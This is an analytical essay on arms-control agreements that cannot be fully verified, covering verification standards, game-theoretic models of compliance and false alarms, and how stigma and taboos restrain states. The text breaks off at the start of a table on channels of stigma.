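# Arms-control agreements that cannot be fully verified, and the role of stigma

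## What is a partly verifiable arms-control agreement?

Arms-control agreements are promises between states to limit or give up certain weapons and military activities. States can check some of these promises closely. Under START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, inspectors from each country could visit the other's bases at short notice, pick a deployed missile and check that it carried no more warheads than the other country had declared. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no comparable inspections of the laboratories where a state might break the ban.

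A partly verifiable arms-control agreement is one under which some of the banned conduct is likely to go undetected, or to be detected too late to matter. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is an example. Verifiability is a matter of degree. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, points out that no treaty is fully verifiable and that each carries some risk of undetected violations. An undetected violation might be a few extra warheads under START I, but could be a whole weapons programme under the BWC.

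Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. Monitoring systems collect the data and analysts sort it, but according to Woolf, political leaders make the final decision on whether it shows a violation, and some ambiguity almost always remains when they do. The evidence comes mainly from national technical means and on-site inspection. National technical means are a state's own remote monitoring systems, such as satellites and seismometers, which it uses to check others and would mostly run even without a treaty. On-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to the place where a violation might occur, and it depends on the host's consent. Even with that consent, a visit shows only one place at one time, according to an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009).

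Norms, stigma and taboos may still restrain a state where compliance cannot be verified. A norm is a shared expectation about what states ought to do. Stigma is the mark of disgrace attached to a weapon and to whoever has or uses it. A government can follow a norm grudgingly, after weighing the advantages of breaking it, but a taboo is a norm so strong that officials hardly consider the banned act as an option.

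### Research, possession, testing and use

A treaty may ban research on a weapon, possession, testing, use, or some combination, and outsiders can detect some of these activities much more easily than others. Use is usually the easiest to detect because it takes place beyond the user's control, leaves casualties and physical traces, and gives the enemy a strong reason to publicise both. Large tests can be nearly as easy to detect, but a small one inside a closed building may leave no sign. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris across borders, and seismometers in other countries pick up underground explosions.

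The difficulty of verifying possession depends largely on the weapon's size. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but Ifft (2014) notes in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* that small, easily hidden objects are the hardest to find, and gives the nuclear warhead as the obvious example. Research is even harder to verify because it may need only a few people and ordinary equipment, and much of it is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Even an inspector who visited the right laboratory at the right time could see every instrument and not know what the work was for.

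Negotiators have often limited a ban to what they could verify. The SALT I agreement of 1972 limited missile launchers rather than missiles or warheads, a choice the Congressional Research Service (1982) attributes partly to the limits of monitoring. According to Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, the partial test ban of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban would need. The states that wrote the BWC instead banned biological weapons outright, without providing for inspectors.

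Dealing with a violation involves three steps. Detection is finding out that something banned has happened, attribution is establishing who did it, and response is what the other parties then do about it. Attribution is seldom a problem with missile silos, because they stand on a known state's territory. With a suspected poison attack, even detection can be uncertain. In the early 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using a toxin weapon known as "yellow rain", but *Verification* (Krass, 1985) reported a suggestion that American analysts had misread the evidence.

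Ifft considers the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification regimes, and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran. American critics of arms control made a similar complaint during the Cold War. In *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dewey (1987) argued that Moscow had faced almost no political or military consequences for violations that Washington had already found. His best-known case was a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which he said breached the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Even this large radar, by his account, went unnoticed for about 18 months because US intelligence did not know to look there.

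### How much verification is enough?

Part of this question is technical. Seismologists, for instance, can calculate the probability that a network of instruments will detect an underground explosion of a given size. But as Krass observes, a government cannot decide from that calculation whether to insist on a 90 per cent chance of detection or to trust that a 30 per cent chance would deter a cheater. That depends on how hostile the parties are and how much harm a successful violation would do. Mayhew and colleagues, drawing on more recent negotiations, also conclude that "sufficient confidence" is a political standard. Closer inspection also exposes military secrets, so states rarely want as much of it at home as they want abroad.

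The United States has argued over the standard more openly than any other country. In the 1970s, during the SALT talks with the Soviet Union, officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the danger. Woolf explains that "militarily significant" violations are those that might undermine the security of the parties, such as hiding a force large enough to change the outcome of a war, but not moving a missile without the proper notice.

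Harold Brown, defence secretary under President Carter, defended this standard to the Senate by saying that a cheating state would face a "double bind". Its violations would be either too small to matter or large enough to be detected in time. This is a good argument for large arsenals, but Krass notes that it assumes both sides already have so many weapons that a modest secret addition changes little, and it weakens as the permitted number falls. Mayhew and colleagues point out that hiding a tenth of 4,000 warheads matters much less than hiding a tenth of 100, and that one or two hidden warheads could have strategic consequences in a world that had given up nuclear weapons. The BWC sets the permitted number at zero, so Brown's argument supports it only if a small secret stock would be of little military use, which requires separate evidence about the weapon.

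Even where the reasoning holds, it can be hard to defend in public. Krass discusses a proposal to end the production of nuclear explosive material, whose proponents would have called the ban adequately verifiable if monitors had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production equal to a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. One per cent of the stockpile a year was enough for at least 1,000 weapons, and Brown himself warned that a president who called such a margin adequate would probably end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

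The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" with "effective" verification in the 1980s. Its officials believed that the Soviet Union would break treaty provisions even when doing so brought no military gain, and that the United States would suffer politically if Moscow seemed to violate treaties at will. Effective verification therefore still meant detecting militarily significant violations in time, but it also meant detecting lesser ones that might call for a political response.

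Analysts disagree about how much this changed. Krass dismissed the new word as little more than a semantic and symbolic device, whereas Dewey thought the test was more stringent because it emphasized on-site inspection. Woolf finds that the two standards looked quite similar once officials had a treaty to defend. Paul Nitze, a Reagan adviser, testified for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in terms Brown could have used, claiming high but not perfect confidence that the Soviet Union could not deploy a "militarily meaningful" force unnoticed. The practice of verification changed more than the standard did, since that treaty put foreign inspectors at missile sites on American and Soviet soil, which SALT had never done.

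The choice of adjective reflected a disagreement about what verification is for. One senator told Brown that the word "adequately" bothered him, and asked how Mrs Brown would feel if she heard that her husband had been adequately faithful. Brown replied that it would depend on the alternative. Krass borrows a classification that divides American opinion into three schools. The "substantive" school worried about militarily significant violations. The "legalistic" school held that every breach mattered, because a government that tolerated small ones would lose credibility when it objected to large ones. The "metaphysical" school presumed that the Soviet Union was cheating and wanted proof that it was not.

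No monitoring system can prove that there are no violations, so anyone who demands such proof will reject every treaty. Ifft recalls how long it took to convince people that Iraq had no Scud missiles left, even though Scuds are large and inspectors had unlimited access.

Governments have also signed agreements with no provisions for verification, such as the 2002 Moscow Treaty on American and Russian strategic warheads. Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, told the Senate that the treaty did not need detailed verification provisions because neither side had an interest in evading it. According to another passage in The Foreign Service Journal, an administration that cannot get effective verification should say so, but can still pursue the agreement if it judges that to be in the country's interest.

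### Five treaties compared

Treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons show how loosely the scope of a ban and the strength of the checks can fit together.

| Agreement | What it bans | What is open to checking, and by whom | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol (1925) | Use of chemical and biological weapons in war | Reports of use, by the warring states and outside observers; the treaty has no inspectors | Research, production and stocks, none of which it bans; the author of a disputed attack |
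| Partial test ban (1963) | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | Explosions, by states with their own satellites and radiation sensors | Weapons work and preparations before a test; underground tests remain lawful |
| BWC (1972) | Development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons | Suspicious activity, through consultation between the parties and their own intelligence; no inspectors | Work inside laboratories, small stocks and the purpose of dual-use research |
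| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC, in force since 1997) | Development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons | Declared stocks, their destruction and relevant industrial plants, by international inspectors, who can also investigate suspect sites and alleged use | Undeclared stocks and sites; activity at declared plants between visits |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT, 1996, not yet in force) | All nuclear explosions | Signals in the ground, sea and air, by an international network and by states themselves; on-site inspections only once the treaty is in force | Explosions too small for the instruments to identify; weapons research without an explosion |

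Whether a treaty is partly verifiable depends on how well the available evidence can reveal the banned act, and the number of inspectors is only a rough guide to that. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty provides for no inspectors, yet Krass counts it among the agreements that states could verify with very high confidence, because its negotiators had limited the ban to explosions that others could detect from a distance. The Chemical Weapons Convention does provide for inspectors, but a state could still keep secret stocks.

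### How common are agreements without checks?

Two teams have tried to quantify this using the arms-control database of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body has access and can confirm what states report. At the second, states report on themselves, and at the third, parties can only raise concerns. The fourth level has no oversight at all and is the largest group, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements.

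*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for "verification intensity". The score combines the number of checking mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of inspectors, whether inspections start automatically, provisions for national technical means, and how much of a weapon's life cycle the checks cover. START I scores highest, at 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scores 18.82. Treaties on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average, but Miars and colleagues think politics explains the outliers better than danger does. Most of the highest-scoring agreements are between Washington and Moscow, two powers with equal incentive and ability to demand rigorous checks from each other.

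Both figures deserve some caution because they come from a two-day research sprint in April 2026 and depend on the teams' own coding. Miars and colleagues also chose the weights for their ranking, giving the most to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and the ranking shifts when a user changes the settings in their online tool. Tefera and colleagues name SALT among the achievements of independent inspection, but SALT I relied entirely on national technical means, and the inspectors under START I came from the other party rather than an independent body. A recount would probably still find that many agreements have no formal oversight, though the exact percentage might change. Both teams measured what treaties provide for, so their numbers do not show how likely violators were to be caught or how often states complied.

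## Why would a state keep a promise that others cannot fully check?

A government that could secretly break an arms-control agreement has to weigh what it would gain against the chance that others find out and what they would do in response. Political scientists usually study this choice as a repeated game, in which the same parties face the same decision many times and can respond to each other's earlier conduct. In such a game, a state may have good reason to keep an agreement even if others can't check it well. A short formula shows how the strength of that reason depends on a few quantities.

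### The compliance condition

Suppose that two states have given up a weapon, and that in each period, say a year, one of them can either comply or cheat. Its choice depends on six quantities:

- g, the gain from cheating for one period
- p, the chance per period that others catch a state that is cheating
- L, the loss in every later period once the agreement has collapsed, such as the cost of a renewed arms race
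- S, the one-off cost of disgrace when the cheating comes to light
- k, the cost of cheating in each period even if nobody finds out, for instance because officials have internalised the norm and follow it when no one is looking
- δ, the weight the state puts on the next period compared with this one

Cheating for one period brings g and costs k straight away. With probability p the other side catches it, and the agreement is over from the next period on. The state then loses L next year, L again the year after, and so on. In today's terms that is δL + δ²L + δ³L and so forth, which adds up to δL/(1 − δ). The disgrace comes once, next year, and weighs δS today. Multiplying these delayed costs by p and adding k gives the full expected cost of cheating, so the state complies when

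g ≤ k + δp[L/(1 − δ) + S]

The same comparison applies to a state that plans to cheat every year. If the first year of cheating does the state more harm than good, so does each later year.

The formula is only an illustration. No one can measure military advantage and disgrace on the same scale, and a real government would have to guess at all six values.

If δ = 0.9, L = 1 and p = 0.1, the future losses add up to ten times L, and a one-in-ten chance of suffering them, discounted by a year, is an expected loss of 0.9. Without any stigma (S and k both zero), the agreement therefore survives temptations up to 0.9. Monitoring this weak would miss a violation nine years out of ten, yet it deters cheating for a gain almost as large as the agreement's yearly value, because a state caught once loses that value in every later year. A state that cheated continuously would more likely than not be caught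 within seven years.

If the temptation rises to g = 2, the agreement needs p of at least 0.22 without stigma, more than double the original chance of detection. Stigma can substitute for the extra detection. A disgrace of S = 10 raises the largest temptation the agreement can withstand to only 1.8, but adding k = 0.3 raises it to 2.1, which is enough.

| Chance of detection per period | Largest temptation the agreement survives, no stigma | The same with S = 10 and k = 0.3 |
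|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 4.8 |

When p, the chance of detection, is zero, only k is left. Fear of disgrace cannot restrain a government that is certain of keeping its secret, so stigma that works through exposure needs some chance of detection. That chance can come from defectors as well as from inspectors or satellites. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, recall that Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. A government can seldom rule out such accidents, so p is rarely exactly zero.

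The other quantities matter as much as p. If the other parties would not punish a violation, as Dewey complained Washington did not, L falls towards zero and better detection does little to deter cheating. If few states want the weapon, g is close to zero and states will keep almost any agreement, which is why sceptics say that treaties ban only what states do not want.

The length of a "period" also needs some thought, because it stands for the time the other side takes to notice and react. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, remark that if a state can answer its rival's move within a week, an analyst should simply model a new game every week. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, puts the delay into the formula itself. In his version a state keeps an agreement when

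rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)]

Here Δ is the time before the other side detects cheating and responds, r is the rate at which the state discounts the future, a is its yearly payoff from cheating while the other side complies, z is its yearly payoff under the agreement, and c is its yearly loss without cooperation. With a = 2, z = 0.5, c = 1 and a discount rate of 10 per cent, the agreement holds even if detection and response take almost seven years.

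That looks generous, but it assumes that the injured state can still retaliate when it learns the truth. A weapon that could decide a war within the seven years would make that assumption false, which is why the standard of adequate verification requires detection in time to respond.

### When honest conduct looks like cheating

So far the only possible error has been a missed violation, but evidence can also point to cheating that never happened, as the "yellow rain" samples may have done. Suppose that honest periods set off an alarm 5 per cent of the time, that cheating periods still do so 10 per cent of the time, and that any alarm ends the deal.

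False alarms weaken the agreement in two ways. Cheating adds less risk than before, raising the yearly chance of collapse only from 5 to 10 per cent. The deal is also worth less to an honest state, because a false alarm will eventually end it, after 20 periods on average. Its discounted value falls from 10 to L/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 6.9. With S and k at zero, the tolerable temptation is 0.9 × 0.05 × 6.9, or about 0.31, roughly a third of what it was. Stigma also deters less, since a state that expects to be accused anyway loses less by cheating.

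The other side could respond less strictly by ignoring half the alarms or by investigating each one before acting. The table compares these responses using the same values of δ and L, assuming that investigations clear four in five false alarms but also mistakenly clear one in ten true ones.

| Response | Chance per period that an honest state loses the deal | Chance per period that a cheat loses it | Largest temptation the deal survives | Average life if the state is honest |
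|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the deal at any alarm | 5% | 10% | 0.31 | 20 periods |
| Overlook every second alarm | 2.5% | 5% | 0.18 | 40 periods |
| Investigate, then end it if doubts remain | 1% | 9% | 0.66 | 100 periods |

Plain forgiveness doubles how long the agreement lasts but weakens deterrence, so it suits agreements where the temptation to cheat is small and the evidence is poor. Strictness is better when the temptation is large, if the evidence is clear enough for honest states to avoid punishment. Investigation works better than either here because it treats honest and cheating states differently. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) gives the example of a treaty that could let inspectors drill for radioactivity wherever seismometers suggested a secret nuclear explosion. The inspectors would still miss some explosions, but they would almost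 never accuse an innocent state.

O'Neill objects to rating a verification system by its chance of detecting a violation alone. Harold Brown described such a scale in 1979, on which "high confidence" meant a chance of at least 90 per cent. A government could score 100 per cent by declaring a violation whatever the evidence, but the treaty would collapse. A fair rating must therefore also include the rate of false alarms and show how it changes with the chance of detection.

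Better monitoring can leave a government less sure that an apparent violation is real. In O'Neill's worked example, an old test signals "guilty" in 30 per cent of violations and 20 per cent of honest cases, while a new one does so in 76 and 10 per cent. The inspected state cheats 53 per cent of the time under the old test but only 12 per cent under the new one. Yet the chance that a "guilty" signal reflects a real violation falls from 63 to 50 per cent, because cheating is now so rare that false alarms are about as common as correct ones. O'Neill was answering Reagan officials such as Eugene Rostow, head of the US arms control agency, who wanted provisions that minimised ambiguity. In the example, that aim would have led them to choose the old test, which deters less cheating.

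In a second example, a better test slightly raises cheating, from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent. The new test is especially reliable when the observer accuses sparingly, so the observer becomes more cautious about accusing, and the other side expects this and cheats more. Both examples use invented numbers, so they prove only that such effects can occur, not how often they do.

Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, identifies factors that can sustain an agreement without a third party to enforce it, and finds a related paradox in which states use verification technology less often as it improves. O'Neill's reasoning suggests one explanation, that states are less likely to cheat when they expect to be caught, so others have less reason to inspect. If so, a rarely used inspection system may be working well, and the number of inspections is a poor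 measure of its value.

### Agreeing on terms comes first

The compliance condition assumes that an agreement already exists. Fearon's main argument is that states must first bargain over its terms, and that this bargaining may fail before enforcement matters. Two governments might both prefer any of several treaties to none but disagree over which one to adopt.

Fearon models the dispute as a war of attrition. Each state holds out for its preferred version, even though the delay hurts it, hoping the other gives way. Once one concedes, they enter a repeated game like the one above. A government that cares a lot about the future (a high δ) is easier to hold to a treaty, but it also has more to gain from better terms because it will live with them for longer, which can make agreements harder to reach. In one of his numerical examples, with a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the least efficient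 outcome has an average delay of a year, and halving the rate doubles the delay. He acknowledges that the result is less certain when states can offer compromises between the two versions.

Fearon's evidence comes from the early Cold War. The Soviet Union refused foreign inspectors in the 1950s, and Washington said arms control was unenforceable without them. But John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, wrote in a 1955 memo that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon reads the memo as a decision to hold out for better terms. By the time of SALT I, satellites could check the main limits, and the hardest arguments were over which missiles to count and who would back down. Fearon adds that American officers who objected to the monitoring often simply disliked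 the deal.

Fearon presents this as a sketch, and he accepts that poor monitoring also kept serious talks from starting. Still, his argument is a reason not to take every complaint about verification at face value. Governments negotiate seriously where they expect to be able to enforce the result, so existing treaties may have a good compliance record partly because states never attempted the agreements they expected to be unable to enforce. Where monitoring looks hopeless, Fearon expects states to discuss how to improve it, to sign vague commitments for political effect, or not to bargain at all. A ban without inspectors might be one of those vague commitments, but its text alone is not enough to tell.

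### Shared expectations and clear lines

In some situations neither side wants to cheat. Suppose that each state gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it arms while the other holds back, 2 if both arm, and 0 if it alone holds back. Each does best when both hold back, and arms only because it fears being left defenceless. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but are each tempted to settle for a safe hare if they doubt the others. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

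Verification here only has to raise each side's confidence in the others above the threshold, without threatening to punish cheating. A treaty with modest checks, or a long habit of restraint, might be enough. Repeated interaction can create similar incentives where cheating is more tempting. When the compliance condition holds, a state does best by keeping the agreement as long as it expects the others to keep it too. If it expects the agreement to collapse next year whatever it does, it may as well arm now.

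But doubt can also cause an arms race. Downs and colleagues compare three ways of slowing a race (unilateral steps, tacit bargaining and formal negotiation) when states misrepresent their aims, have poor intelligence, misread what they see or lack full control of their own forces. They find that some combinations of preferences that would not cause a race under perfect information can do so when information is imperfect.

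A well-meant unilateral step may misfire. If one side builds defences that make each enemy weapon a tenth less effective, the enemy might build fewer weapons because each achieves less, or more because it needs more to do the same job. Without further assumptions, either result is possible.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) found that people who cannot talk, or cannot trust what they hear, can coordinate because their expectations settle on whatever stands out, which he calls a focal point. Two strangers who must split $100 without communicating can settle on half each. A retreating army can halt at a river because both commanders see it as the obvious place to stop, whereas a line drawn a mile further back would invite another push. Schelling argues that a focal point has to differ from the alternatives in kind, since a limit that differs only in degree gives no reason to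 stop there rather than a little further on.

His best-known case is poison gas in the Second World War. The belligerents could have tried to permit gas against soldiers only, or by defending forces only, or after a warning, and some of these rules might have been fairer to both sides. But any rule that allowed some gas would have required them to settle how much, where and in what circumstances, while a rule of "no gas" would not. A simple rule has a large advantage when each side can only guess which rule the other has in mind and a failed first attempt may end all restraint. He makes the same point about Korea, where the line between atomic and other weapons was much easier to hold than any limit on the size of atomic bombs would have been.

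Schelling's analysis suggests where to look for the terms of a tacit agreement, but he says it gives no new estimate of the chance of reaching one. It does explain why a simple ban can help when verification is weak. If any use is a breach, the parties need not argue over whether a particular attack was within the rules, which largely removes one kind of false alarm.

A ban on possession sets a limit of zero. This is the clearest line available, but Coe and Vaynman note that it needs closer monitoring than a higher limit would.

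### Monitoring that reassures may also expose

States often refuse inspections that could reveal cheating. Yet in 2016 they spent about 2.2 per cent of the world's output on their armed forces, and in principle they could have reached the same balance of power for less. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because an inspector who can see whether a state is arming can usually see other things as well, such as where its defences are weak.

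In their model one state may arm and the other wants to stop it. The state that may arm decides whether to open itself to monitoring. Openness makes secret arming easier to detect, but it may also improve the other side's prospects in a war or an arms race. A workable deal has to be transparent enough to deter cheating and closed enough that the monitoring state would not rather exploit what it learns. There are three possible results:

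- A closed deal, without cooperative monitoring, when a state's own intelligence is good enough for the temptation at hand.
- An open deal, with inspections or similar access, when outside intelligence falls short but inspectors would reveal little else of military value.
- No deal, when any access that would satisfy one side would endanger the other.

A closed deal depends on much the same comparison as the compliance condition. The reward for complying, weighted by the chance that cheating is detected, must at least match the expected gain from secret arming, minus its cost. For open deals, the model shows that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, and monitoring would never have to be perfect, because the inspected state is better off with the deal than without it. Coe and Vaynman therefore conclude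 that the obstacle is what else inspectors might learn.

The historical cases fit the three results fairly well. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspectors, since a battleship took years to build, mostly in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspections, because conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to war. Britain refused inspections because its stocks had run so low that inspectors would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard" and shown France how little Britain's promise of protection was worth.

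The United States signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles even though its officials knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations despite inspections. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not keep track of them. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own soil. A later plan gave inspectors access to one missile plant, where a sensor could recognise a banned missile as it left without revealing the design of other missiles.

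Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on captured tapes and other research, argue that Saddam was protecting his own life. The security office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded him, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was backing plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. In the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman show that a state can have reasons for secrecy other than hiding an intention to arm. In their model, a state without a deal stays closed to protect its position in a conflict, even when everyone already knows that it will arm. Treating secrecy as evidence of cheating, as American officials did with Iraq, is therefore likely to cause false alarms.

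Coe and Vaynman are less convincing when they claim that sufficiently intrusive inspections would have satisfied Washington and averted the war. They point to the thorough search of Iraq after the invasion, but that search took place under occupation, with the regime gone. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro had argued that no inspection could prove the absence of a programme, and the long disbelief over Iraq's missing Scuds supports them. Another weakness is that Coe and Vaynman's model allows missed violations but no false alarms, so it cannot represent a monitoring state that wrongly concludes that the other side is cheating.

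The authors add that the arms races they studied make up almost 40 per cent of all military spending in two centuries. This figure does not show how much of that spending better inspection arrangements would have prevented. Fearon offers another explanation for some of the spending in the 1950s, which is that Washington preferred to hold out. The authors' model has little room for such delay, because only the monitoring state makes offers and it knows what the other state will accept.

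### Why some technologies are easier to limit

The technology partly determines how much an inspector needs to see and how much else he would learn. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) separate two properties that the term "dual use" covers. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, based on the technology's physical features, how a state develops and deploys it, and how long it takes to convert one version into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to monitor a technology more closely when its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, but close monitoring is more dangerous for the inspected state when the technology is widely used, because inspectors would learn more about other things.

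Vaynman and Volpe assessed 24 technologies and 29 episodes in which states reached, or failed to reach, agreement on them. They sorted the results into four groups:

| | Used for a few purposes | Used widely |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range rockets from about 1970: few obstacles, several ways to monitor | Warships and aircraft: agreements rely on national intelligence or restricted access |
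| Military use hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: needs intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate | Drones, cyber weapons and modern space systems: almost no agreements |

They call the last group a "dead zone" because the inspections needed to detect cheating would also reveal too much other information. The failed Cold War talks on anti-satellite weapons are an example.

The scheme also suggests another explanation for a case that Coe and Vaynman use. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but reached agreement on SALT I in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe accept that satellites helped, but argue that the rockets had also changed. By the 1970s, military missiles sat in underground silos at isolated sites, while civilian rockets stood at launch centres that looked nothing like them. If they are right, states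 can make a partly verifiable agreement easier to check, even without inspectors, through the way they build and deploy a weapon.

The count is less conclusive than 24 technologies might suggest, because Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies by their own qualitative judgement and only two fall in the most favourable group. They also left out components such as microprocessors, so the data don't directly test limits on computing hardware. They explain that states have had little to gain from banning such components, so counting the absence of treaties would have made the theory look stronger than it should.

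Biological weapons do not fit the scheme well. By their account, many dangerous agents have peaceful uses and are hard to identify as weapons, and civilian biotechnology reaches into much of the economy, although only specialised military units would handle the weapons. States nevertheless banned them in the BWC, which has no inspectors. A theory about which inspections governments will accept cannot do much to explain why they would keep a treaty that has none. Under the compliance condition, a ban with such a low p can hold only if the weapon offers little gain, the agreement's collapse would be very damaging, or officials would be reluctant to cheat even in secret.

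## How can stigma restrain a state, and how could we tell?

Constructivists have the most developed account of why officials might be reluctant to cheat even in secret. These political scientists study how shared ideas shape what states want and consider acceptable. Their work on weapons deals mainly with open use in war, so it matters which parts of their account also apply to secret cheating.

### How a weapon becomes a category apart

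Price (1995), in *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, asks why chemical weapons, among countless military innovations, are stigmatized as morally illegitimate. Price notes that people who condemned gas as cruel rarely compared its effects with those of high explosives, while its defenders did. This weakens the obvious explanation, that the stigma exists because gas is unusually cruel. Writing about Syria in 2013, Price added that he did not think death by gas was necessarily more horrible than death by other weapons.

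Delegates to the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 banned poison with no real debate, because everyone already took that prohibition for granted. *The development of the norm against the use of poison* (Moon, 2008) finds that the norm against chemical and biological weapons builds on this older taboo, which military manuals invoked to separate soldierly conduct from crime. The delegates also discussed shells filled with asphyxiating gas before anyone had developed them. The American delegation rejected the ban on these shells, but one of its members noticed "a certain disposition" among the others "to attach odium" to that position.

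Later restraint strengthened the stigma, whatever the reason for that restraint. At a US Senate hearing on Iraq in 1990, a speaker said that chemical weapons must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used them. Nobody present knew why Germany had held back. Not using gas also became a mark of "civilised" states, and for decades governments quietly tolerated the use of gas outside the industrialised world.

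Nuclear weapons could easily have become ordinary. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them, and Dulles thought the smaller ones would inevitably gain "conventional" status. Tannenwald (2005) explains in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* why they were wrong. Traditional military thinking treated weapons as morally neutral and judged only how they were used. Protest movements, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons argued that any use of the bomb was wrong, and their view prevailed despite long resistance from the US government. The military stalemate between the superpowers also helped, but only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had begun to form.

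Tannenwald does not dispute Schelling's view that the line between atomic and other weapons is conspicuous, but she argues that focal points are not natural. People had to create this one and then defend it as engineers produced smaller bombs.

Tannenwald uses "taboo" to mean the belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, not the record of non-use, which could have other causes. She finds evidence for the belief in how people talk about the weapons, in treaties and institutions, and in changes in policy, such as the removal of nuclear weapons from the US Army and Marines. Despite this belief, the nuclear powers have never accepted a general legal ban on use, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five of them keep the weapons, and prepare to use them, until they disarm. The taboo is therefore evidence about the use of nuclear weapons, which no state could hide, and much weaker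 evidence about whether stigma would stop a state from secretly building something.

### How a norm spreads

In Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, a norm starts with "norm entrepreneurs", people who campaign for it. Their examples include Henry Dunant, the Swiss banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention. If the campaigners persuade enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point and spreads quickly in a "cascade". It may then become internalised, so people follow it almost automatically.

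Norms have rarely reached a tipping point before about a third of states adopted them. The first twenty countries to give women the vote did so over more than eighty years, but some 48 more followed in the two decades after 1930. Sixty states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and by that December, on Finnemore and Sikkink's count, 124 had accepted the treaty. They admit that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to predict it. A count of supporters can also mislead, because a state that never wanted landmines gives up nothing by renouncing them. Support from Britain and France, which produced mines, therefore counted for more. The norm spread quickly even though the United States stayed out of the treaty.

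Governments that join during a cascade don't necessarily believe in the norm. They may want to be seen as legitimate, partly because their own citizens judge them by what other countries say, or they may want to belong. Leaders also want others to think well of them and want to think well of themselves. Only the last of these motives could restrain a leader who was certain of never being caught.

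### How states respond to the label

Stigma takes some effort to impose. Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman and describes how states label another state, attach a stereotype to the label, separate "them" from "us", and then take away status or opportunities. A published ranking of corrupt countries, for instance, labels its worst performers and may affect their aid, but full stigma also involves exclusion and loss of status. Stigma also depends on the group of states trying to impose it, which Adler-Nissen calls the "audience of normals" and whose members often disagree about whom to punish and how.

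The accused state can respond in several ways. West Germany accepted the stigma of Nazism after 1945 and over decades earned respect for its willingness to face the past. Austria is her example of a state that accepts what counts as deviant but denies that it is deviant itself, and Cuba of one that takes pride in the label. The response depends largely on whether the state shares the norm behind the accusation and can withstand isolation. A poor country that needs aid has few choices, while a very powerful one may feel able to ignore the shaming.

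The harm that disgrace does therefore varies between governments, not just between weapons. A government that gains support at home by defying its accusers could even benefit. *When Stigmatization Fails*, an article on Russia after its annexation of Crimea in 2014, finds that diplomatic isolation and sanctions did not deter Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022. It attributes this mainly to a weak effort by the accusers, who struggled to stay united and impose heavy enough penalties, and partly to Russia's attempts to stigmatize them in return. That case concerned territory rather than weapons, but a campaign against a weapon would need the same unity.

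### Five channels, and which of them need detection

Stigma can reach a decision by several routes, and they differ in how much they depend on somebody finding out.

| Channel | How it restrains a government | Does it need detection? |
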